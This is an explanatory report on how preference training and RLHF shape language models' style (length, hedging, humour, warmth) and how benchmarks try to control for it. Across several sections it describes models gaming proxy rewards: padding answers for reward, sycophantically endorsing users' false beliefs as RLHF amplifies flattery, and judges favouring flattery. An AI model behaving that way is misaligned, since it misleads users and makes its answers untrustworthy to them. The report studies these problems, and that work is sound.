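# Verbosity, humour, confidence and engagement in language models: how training sets them and what happens when they are optimised

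## What these stylistic preferences are and how training sets them

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat assistants built on these models differ in style as well as knowledge. Some answer in a line and others in a page. Some joke, some sound sure of everything, and some are friendly to the point of flattery. Much of an assistant's style comes from training, especially training on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers choose some of these traits deliberately, while others are unintended side effects.

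Answers to a factual question can vary widely in style while giving the same fact. Suppose someone asks an assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The British Food Standards Agency's *Home food fact checker* gives a limit of 24 hours, and all six of these invented answers use that figure.

| Style | Answer |
|---|---|
| Brief | One day. |
| Long | One day. Chill it quickly, ideally within an hour of cooking, and split it into small portions so that it cools faster. Raw rice can carry spores of a bacterium, *Bacillus cereus*, that survive cooking, and the risk grows while the rice sits at room temperature. Reheat it only once, until it is steaming hot all the way through. |
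| Hedged | Probably about a day, though I'm not certain, and official advice varies. |
| Certain | One day. There is no doubt about this. |
| Joking | One day. After that it stops being a side dish and becomes a biology project. |
| Warm | Good thing to check, and lots of people wonder about it! One day in the fridge. Enjoy your dinner. |

Verbosity is length beyond what the question needs, so a long answer is not verbose if the extra length adds information the reader wants. Someone with a pan of rice still warm on the hob may well want to know to cool it within the hour, but someone deciding whether to throw out Sunday's leftovers has to read a whole paragraph to find the two words they need. An answer that stated the one-day limit for keeping rice three times would be verbose for both of them.

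Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, through its wording or a stated probability. It is separate from whether the answer is right. In the rice question, the hedge is justified because official guidance differs. The USDA's *Leftovers and Food Safety* allows three to four days in the fridge for leftovers in general, while the NZ Herald reports that the US health department gives four to six days for cooked rice. Unlike the brief answer, the certain answer claims that there is no doubt, which is false.

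In this report, humour means wording intended to amuse, whether or not anyone laughs. Warmth is how strongly an answer suggests friendliness and good intent to the reader. Readers will disagree about how warm a sentence is, so measuring warmth requires raters, but they are judging the text itself.

Engagement is how users respond to a model, including how long they talk, whether they return and how they rate answers, so it can't be found in the text of the six answers. A developer who wants a warmer model needs texts and somebody to judge them, but one who wants a more engaging model needs records of how users behave, or a guess at that behaviour.

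Sycophancy, which people confuse with warmth, is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. If a user asks "rice keeps for a week, right?", a warm answer could be "easy to assume, but no, one day". Answering "yes, a week is fine" would be sycophantic even in a cold tone.

### From raw text to a preferred answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. In his lecture slides, the researcher Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. That text includes many styles of writing, and the resulting "base model" can continue in any of them but has no settled style of its own. Lambert's online textbook, the *RLHF Book*, shows this by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B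 Base, a pretrained model from Meta, then ran on into an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's dates in office and stopped.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of questions followed by good answers. If the people who write the examples are brisk, the model will tend to be brisk. However, the examples don't show the model which of two acceptable answers is better, or what to avoid.

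Preference data fills that gap. It consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair marked with the answer that a person or a model preferred. In the standard procedure, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it before proposing an alternative, the fine-tuned model writes both answers and human labellers choose between them. The data doesn't record why a labeller chose an answer. A labeller who picks the long rice answer over the brief one may have valued the advice about cooling, or may have liked that the answer looked thorough.

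From these marks the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. It is often the fine-tuned model itself with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

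Here *x* is the prompt, *y₁* and *y₂* are the two answers, and *r* is the score. The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted percentages fit the labellers' recorded choices as closely as possible.

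The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the name for training a model in this way to produce answers that score highly with a reward model. The developer does not let the model chase the score without limit, however. The objective is reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

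$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The symbol π stands for the probabilities that the model under training assigns to possible answers, and π_start for the probabilities it assigned just after SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π_start, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised, so a small β allows large changes that increase the reward. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it was trained on, and because the model under training can otherwise collapse into giving a single high-scoring answer.

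Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) as an alternative that trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes each preferred answer more likely, and each rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. DPO has the same objective as the reward-model approach, so a bias in the preference data reaches the model with either method.

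Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, but a model's manner is still set mostly in the preference stage, which the *RLHF Book* describes as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert's appendix to the book, *Beyond "Just Style"*, compares how two versions of Tülu 3 70B, one trained with SFT only and one with SFT followed by DPO, explain what RLHF is. The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The DPO version gave similar information under headings, with numbered points, a bulleted list of applications, a numbered list of challenges and a closing paragraph. Its answer was much longer, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO meant to control length. This is only one prompt and one pair of models, but *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also found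 that answers grew longer after reinforcement learning in all three settings it studied.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers cannot reward helpfulness directly in this procedure, so they reward a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the quality they want. A labeller's quick choice stands in for what a user would be glad of later, and the reward model's score stands in for the labeller's choice. Part of that score may reflect a surface feature that often goes along with good answers.

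An example with invented numbers shows how optimisation affects such a feature. Suppose a cheerful opening line such as "Great question!" makes no difference to the rest of the answer, and that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one with the opener 55% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, this slight preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, so a reward model that has learned the preference correctly adds about 0.2 points for the opener.

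For the optimisation step there is an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues restate from earlier work. The ideal trained model takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward, and rescales so that everything sums to one:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because of the division by β, the odds that an answer uses the opener rise by a factor of (0.55/0.45) to the power 1/β. For a starting model that used the opener in 20% of its answers (odds of 1 to 4), the results are as follows.

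| Penalty coefficient β | Answers with the opener after optimisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

With β at 0.05, raters who were almost indifferent produce a model that says "Great question!" nearly every time. The reward model recorded their slight preference accurately, and the optimiser raised it to the twentieth power. The settings in the lower rows are plausible. Singhal and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04 in their standard runs and 0.12 as a deliberately strong penalty. However, real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, and reward scales differ between models.

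The 55% could mean that every rater leans very slightly towards the opener, or that 55% of them always want it and 45% strongly dislike it. The reward model learns the same 0.2 points either way. If the raters are divided, the trained model uses the opener almost all the time, which pleases the narrow majority and annoys everyone else. Lambert similarly observes that RLHF fits the average preference of many labellers, and because average users often like longer answers, models also give longer answers to users who don't want them.

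Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model earns more reward on new prompts as well as old, but the reward does not quite measure what was wanted. Lambert's examples are verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than plainer ones would. Typically, quality improves at first and later declines while the reward keeps climbing. A stronger KL penalty slows this down, but the reward is still only a proxy for the real goal.

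Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general theory, with sycophancy as their main case. They define a model's sycophancy as its average rate of agreement with the user on prompts where the user's stated or implied view is false, which excludes errors the model would have made unprompted. Their central result, which applies to any behaviour, is that optimisation makes the behaviour more common exactly when it correlates positively, among the starting model's answers, with the exponential factor in the formula above. When optimisation is gentle, this means that agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

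Two consequences are less obvious. The size of the shift depends on how mixed the starting model's behaviour was, because a habit that the model almost never shows gives the optimiser little to multiply. In the invented example, with β at 0.1, an opener that began in 0.1% of answers would end in under 1%. And agreeing answers can win most comparisons yet still score lower. Imagine ten pairings of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, where raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairings and 1% of the time in the tenth, because there the error is glaring. What counts is the average of the log-odds, and the one lopsided defeat outweighs the nine mild wins. So a rater pool that leans towards flattery does not guarantee a sycophantic reward model, provided that it punishes some flattery hard enough. (Strong optimisation can upset this again, since a few agreeing answers with extreme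 scores may come to dominate.)

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief to each, and generated 128 answers per question, half endorsing the mistake and half correcting it. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. Optimisation acts on the scores within each prompt, so it would push a model towards the error on about a third of these prompts.

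The answers in that test were written on request, so they may not show what a model would say unasked. Shapira and colleagues partly addressed this in a follow-up. They sampled ordinary answers from an SFT model in larger and larger batches and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Larger batches made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Selecting among finished answers is not training, but it applies the same kind of pressure, and both results were in the direction the theory predicted.

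### Setting style without training

In the scoring test, Shapira and colleagues produced both the answers that endorsed the user's mistake and those that corrected it by changing the instructions, not the training. Such instructions usually go in the system prompt, which is text that the developer puts before the user's first message. For that conversation, "Answer in one sentence and do not joke" would turn the long rice answer into something like the brief one, and deleting the line would restore the default. This works because the model was earlier trained to follow instructions; a base model might treat the line as text to continue.

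From outside, it is hard to tell whether a model's style comes from its training or its system prompt. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o conspicuously sycophantic, OpenAI had changed the model's weights and its system prompt at the same time.

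## How a change of style differs from a change in factual quality

A change to an answer is purely stylistic if the answer still makes the same claims, each as strongly as before. One way to test this is to list the claims a sensible reader would take each version to make, including implied ones, and how firmly it makes them. As answers to "How long can I keep it?", "One day" and "You can keep it for one day" produce the same list, so they differ only in style. Factual quality depends on whether the listed claims are true, whether their strength fits the evidence, and whether anything the reader needed is missing.

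A hedge changes both the wording and the content of an answer. "Probably about a day" is a less firm claim about how long cooked rice can be kept than "One day", and that can make the answer better or worse. If a model is right on such questions seven times in ten, "probably" describes its reliability better than a flat statement would.

Extra length changes the content only if it adds claims, as the advice about cooling the rice does. A word count doesn't distinguish added claims from repetition, which is much of the reason style is hard to measure.

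Jokes are harder to check because their claims are often implied. No reader takes "it becomes a biology project" literally, and what it implies, that old rice grows things, is consistent with the one-day limit. But if the answer were "One day, or a week if you're a student with a cast-iron stomach", a student might half believe that a week is safe. The joke would then imply a false claim without stating it, and the only way to find out is to ask readers what they concluded.

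Taken strictly, the definition excludes some changes that most people would call stylistic. For example, the warm answer about rice said that lots of people wonder about this, which is a claim, but not about rice. When judging factual quality, it is reasonable to count only the claims that bear on the question.

### Rewriting one answer two ways

Ordinary preference data is a poor guide to how much style matters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a sample of 2,500 examples from a widely used training set, human annotators chose the answer with list-style structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. The annotators may have liked lists, or the answers with lists may have been better. The paper then tries to isolate the effect of each feature with paired rewrites.

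They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon or list formatting, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so that both versions carried the traces any rewriting leaves, such as smoother phrasing. They used 100 questions for each of five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference. The team also ran the pairs through reward models and LLM judges (language models that grade or compare answers in place of a person).

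The reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. But LLM judges picked the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Across all five features, the models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

How far these results concern style depends on the rewrites. The examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, all about the benefits of exercise, are not equally clean:

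- The structure example puts the same three benefits into a numbered list, so it is close to purely stylistic.
- The length example adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone. It also weakens "improves" to "may experience".
- The jargon example names a bodily mechanism that the plain version leaves out.
- The vagueness example drops specific claims about visceral fat and inflammation. Vagueness is a matter of content by definition.

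If the other pairs resemble these, a preference for the longer version may partly be a preference for the extra facts.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can recognise the correct answer when style varies. Each prompt has a right answer and a subtly wrong one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown (simple codes for headings, bold type and lists). This gives nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. The styles match in three pairings, the right answer is more elaborate in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three. A reward model is correct when it gives the right answer the higher score, and guessing would achieve 50%.

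| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, yet it did worse than chance when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. On mathematics, its accuracy in those pairings was 28.4%. SOLAR did best when the right answer was the plainer one, so a model's style bias can also favour plainer answers. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by style.

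However, the concise and detailed answers differ in content as well as style. Liu and colleagues made the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, which cut the correct answers in the chat portion from an average of 351 tokens to 40, and a summary that short must drop claims. Comparing plain text with Markdown isolates style better, because the instruction there was to remove the formatting without changing the content.

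### Subtracting style from votes

Paired rewrites require someone to make the pairs. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, has a different kind of data. Its visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that links a reward model's scores to labellers' choices. In August 2024 it introduced "style control", which adds terms for style to that formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe four: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the calculation is

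$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma z, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Here β is a model's score after adjusting for length, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it proportional. A 20-token difference gives a *z* of magnitude 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

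The regression can estimate γ because the length gap varies across votes. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the regression attributes the difference to length.

As an invented example, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes. A's answers are always 400 tokens long and B's are always 200, so *z* is 1/3. Suppose also that fitting the regression to votes from across the whole site gives a γ of 0.75.

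1. A 60% win rate is log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.
2. Length accounts for 0.75 × 1/3, or 0.25.
3. The remainder is 0.405 − 0.25, or 0.155.
4. Converted back to a percentage, log-odds of 0.155 are a win rate of about 54%.

So length explains six of the ten points by which A beat an even split.

When Li and colleagues applied the method to real votes, length had a much larger effect than formatting. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first.

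Arena's *Sentiment Control*, from 2025, extended the method to the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which another language model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for a "roast". In those conversations the user wanted the harsh tone, so it would be a mistake to treat it as mere style.

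Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that the approach is still changing. In August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary formula for its leaderboard of search-equipped models after noticing that style affected votes differently there. This change suggests style control had become the default elsewhere. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases unrelated to how an answer is written. In votes from conversations that had begun with a single model, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

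### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval replaces the voters with an LLM judge. A model answers 805 fixed instructions, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Researchers use AlpacaEval because it is cheap and quick, but the original version was easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

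They proposed reporting an estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. Their regression has three parts:

$$P(\text{win on instruction } i) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta L}{s}\big) + \psi d_i\Big)$$

σ turns log-odds into a probability. θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and ψ*dᵢ* adjusts for how hard the instruction is. In the middle part, Δ*L* is the length difference and *s* is its usual spread, while tanh flattens out so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length part to zero and average the resulting probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

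With this correction, the baseline model's results under the two instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also changed the leaderboard. A Mistral-based model that the company Snorkel had tuned with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for GPT-4's June 2023 version, but its answers were more than twice as long on average. At equal length, their win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%.

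Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of models with Chatbot Arena's. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction, although with 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The result suggests that the judge favoured longer answers more strongly than human voters do. It doesn't show that the corrected figure measures accuracy, because Chatbot Arena's ranking also reflects voters' preferences for style.

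### What the controls leave in and take out

A regression on length removes everything that goes along with length, including information. In the invented example, length accounted for 0.25 of A's lead. Suppose 0.10 of this came from useful warnings in A's longer answers that B's lacked. A fair correction would remove only 0.15 and leave A with a win rate of 56%. The regression removes the full 0.25 and leaves 54%, so A loses credit for the warnings. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. They describe their analysis as observational and say they hope to run randomised trials.

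The same doubt applies to AlpacaEval's results after the correction, in which the concise version of the baseline model still scored about eight points below the standard version. The correction may have been too weak, or the concise answers may have left out useful information, and we can't tell which from the win rates alone.

Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the poor results to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at normal length. The correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty that stops the length term from growing too large brought this down to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. Less extreme methods also work. *Following Length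 Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that asking a model for different lengths moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, and argues that many questions have no well-defined right length to correct towards.

Style control adjusts a model's score only for the features it measures. The 2024 version had no term for tone, so a cheerful model kept any votes it won by being cheerful. It also had no term for refusals, which was correct if the aim was to remove only style, because an answer that refuses differs in content from one that helps, whatever its formatting. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary on the small model's high ranking, attributes GPT-4o-mini's wins over Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests.

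Even with a perfect correction for style, the score would measure only what voters or judges noticed, so it would not reflect factual errors they overlooked.

### Copied style and missing knowledge

An early experiment shows how much raters can overlook. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, did the same but checked the results more carefully. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and other ChatGPT answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

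The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts where ChatGPT used a list, the base model used one 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after the full training. A second sample from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the model's answers to be authoritative in tone before the training and 98% after it. In one example, about a machine learning technique, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was wrong throughout.

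Factual accuracy did not follow. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the scores were:

| Training data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The broad imitation data brought no improvement on a multiple-choice exam or a coding test either.

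It would be too quick to conclude that learning ChatGPT's style damaged the models' knowledge. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, usually a few words long, so a model that had learned to chat might know a fact and still fail to match. Gudibande and colleagues themselves put the decline down to a conflict between conversational training data and the tests. The same reservation applies to the gains in the last row, because those training answers were only a few words long. The imitation data also contained facts that the smaller models did not know, and training a model to state such facts may teach it to guess. So the experiment changed content along with style. Its secure finding is that the raters' approval was no evidence of a gain in accuracy. (GPT-4, acting as judge, followed the same trends as the crowd workers.)

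Companies as well as researchers care about votes, so developers have a reason to tune models for them. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the entry on Chatbot Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the version Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head results, added the downloadable version and changed its rules for developers. The experimental model dropped in rank when the site later controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, so its style had apparently won it some of its votes. Neither the votes nor the correction can show whether the customised version was less accurate than the released one.

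Besides submitting an undisclosed special version, developers can fit a model to the voters by choosing among variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes developers testing models privately on the site and reporting only selected scores. A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best-scoring one is selecting for whatever voters like, even without training on their votes.

### Is tuning style harmless?

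A developer who wants a friendlier or briefer assistant might defend the plan like this:

1. Style can vary while an answer's claims stay fixed.
2. Training a model on texts that differ only in style changes only the model's style.
3. So tuning style leaves accuracy safe.

The first premise mostly holds for a single text, because most styles allow a version that makes the same claims. A careful editor can give the one-day answer about rice a warmer tone, or turn it into a list, without changing the time limit. But an editor can't make a hedged answer sound certain without strengthening its claim, and an answer restricted to one sentence may have no room for the advice about cooling.

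That is not evidence for or against the second premise, which is an empirical claim about training. An editor changes one text, whereas training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every answer, including answers on subjects the training examples never mentioned. Suppose that cheerful passages in the pretraining text contained more mistakes than dry ones. Training the model to write more cheerfully could then also lead it to make more mistakes, even if every training example was correct. This is a guess about how the premise might fail, and only measurement can show whether it does.

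Some evidence suggests that behaviour other than style can change too. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text than the base models, because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. By contrast, *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites work by Xiao and colleagues in which training for a superficial style weakened a model's safeguards. Neither result cleanly isolates the effect of style. ChatGPT's conversations include refusals, so the imitation models had examples of that behaviour as well as of the style.

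Most real training wouldn't meet the second premise's condition anyway, because the two answers in a preference pair usually differ in their claims as well as their style, and raters respond to both. A developer who rewards the answers raters prefer is therefore tuning content too, perhaps unintentionally.

To test properly whether a change of style affects accuracy, researchers would rewrite a set of answers in the new style with every claim intact. They would train one copy of a model on the rewrites and another on neutral versions of the same answers, then compare their accuracy on questions that neither had seen. The second copy is needed because further training in any style might alter accuracy. In a roughly similar experiment on warmth, the warmer models made more factual errors.

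## Why training on rewards makes answers longer

Language models usually give longer answers after RLHF. Researchers had noticed this by 2020, but most dismissed it as a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came simply from longer answers, and found that almost all of it did on one of their three datasets.

### How much of the reward comes from length

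Singhal and colleagues started with SFT versions of Llama-7B, a small model from Meta. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then optimised the language model against it using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the preferences | Mean length before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | General questions | Human labellers | 100 → 230 tokens |
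| Stack | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Upvotes on the site | 203 → 257 tokens |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | A model wrote both answers, under prompts that made one of them worse | 59 → 94 tokens |

The answers on Stack ran into a limit of about 256 tokens, so they might otherwise have grown further.

The extra text was of mixed value. One WebGPT question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but it wrote over 100 words and wrongly claimed that a magnetic force between the two metals would separate them.

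To find out how much of the reward depended on length, the team compared answers of similar length:

1. They sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bands 20 tokens wide.
2. Within each band, they subtracted the average reward before PPO from the average reward after it.
3. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers.
4. They divided the result by the overall rise in reward, which gives the share of the rise that longer answers can't explain.

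Suppose short answers get an average reward of 0 and long ones 1, and PPO raises both averages by 0.1. If the proportion of long answers also rises from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Higher rewards at each length account for only 0.1 of that gain, or 14%. The rest comes from writing long answers more often.

In the real data, this share was about 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure may be higher partly because answers there were already close to the limit, so PPO had less room to lengthen them. Few answers from before and after PPO were similar enough in length to compare on WebGPT and Stack, so the team repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

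These figures don't prove that the added text was padding, since the longer answers may also have contained more facts.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here *L* is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of that length scores 1, and an answer half that length scores 0.5. Neither the question nor the answer's content affects the score.

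They compared the resulting models with the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset, using simulated annotators built on OpenAI models as judges. Each cell gives the win rate against the SFT model, then the mean length in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58%, 230 | 58%, 257 | 63%, 94 |
| PPO with the length formula | 56%, 118 | 59%, 252 | 64%, 98 |
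| The same, without a KL penalty | 53%, 167 | 58%, 248 | 51%, 163 |
| Longest of eight answers from the SFT model | 48%, 141 | 57%, 249 | 52%, 117 |

The formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. The judges may favour length, as Singhal and colleagues warn, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave longer text than PPO with the formula, but the judges preferred it less often. Removing the KL penalty on those two datasets also made answers longer but lowered the win rate.

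Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty changes how the model reaches the target length. The penalty discourages text that the SFT model would rarely write, such as endless repetition, so the model may have to add description instead. If so, a reward for length can make answers somewhat better by accident. Beating an SFT model in this kind of test is also weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people value, since a formula with no information about people's preferences did as well in the experiment.

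### How reward models come to favour length

Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between the answers' scores and their lengths. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect linear increase in score with length.

The preference for longer answers in the training data was much weaker than this might suggest. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

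The reward models seem to have relied on length because they learned so little else. Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the scores a reward model gave the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little that distinguished the answers. In the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the preferred answer was mostly the longer one. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer above the preferred shorter one. On WebGPT, where scores followed length most closely, the reward model agreed with the labellers on only 61.5% of new pairs, less than six percentage points better than always choosing the longer answer.

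A larger, 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate. The criterion that raters judge by can matter more. When the team trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, the correlation with length was about −0.3, and PPO did not make answers longer. A brief refusal is usually harmless, so that data did not teach the reward model to associate length with quality.

DPO also lengthened answers in the same three settings, raising the average from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

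### Penalties and better data

The obvious remedy is to reduce the reward as answers get longer. Singhal and colleagues tried this and several other changes, and compared each resulting model with the model trained by ordinary PPO. In the table, 50% means the judges liked the two models equally. The second number is again the mean length in tokens.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
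| None (ordinary PPO) | 50%, 230 | 50%, 257 | 50%, 94 |
| Length penalty | training failed | training failed | 44%, 72 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45%, 120 | 45%, 250 | 43%, 97 |
| Preference data balanced by length | no result | 57%, 148 | 44%, 82 |
| Extra pairs with mismatched answers | 49%, 139 | 58%, 256 | 44%, 112 |

With the length penalty, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT and Stack. This fits the earlier finding that length was the main way to increase reward. On RLCD, the penalty made answers shorter, but the judges rated them lower. The lower ratings could partly reflect the judges' preference for longer answers.

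The team balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. The correlation between score and length fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack. But accuracy on new pairs also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, where guessing would get 50%, and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. This may be partly because there were fewer pairs to learn from. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1% and the correlation hardly changed, so balanced data does not guarantee an unbiased reward model.

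Even so, on Stack, balancing made answers shorter than the SFT model's, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO. The reward model's accuracy on stored pairs was therefore a poor predictor of how useful it would be in training.

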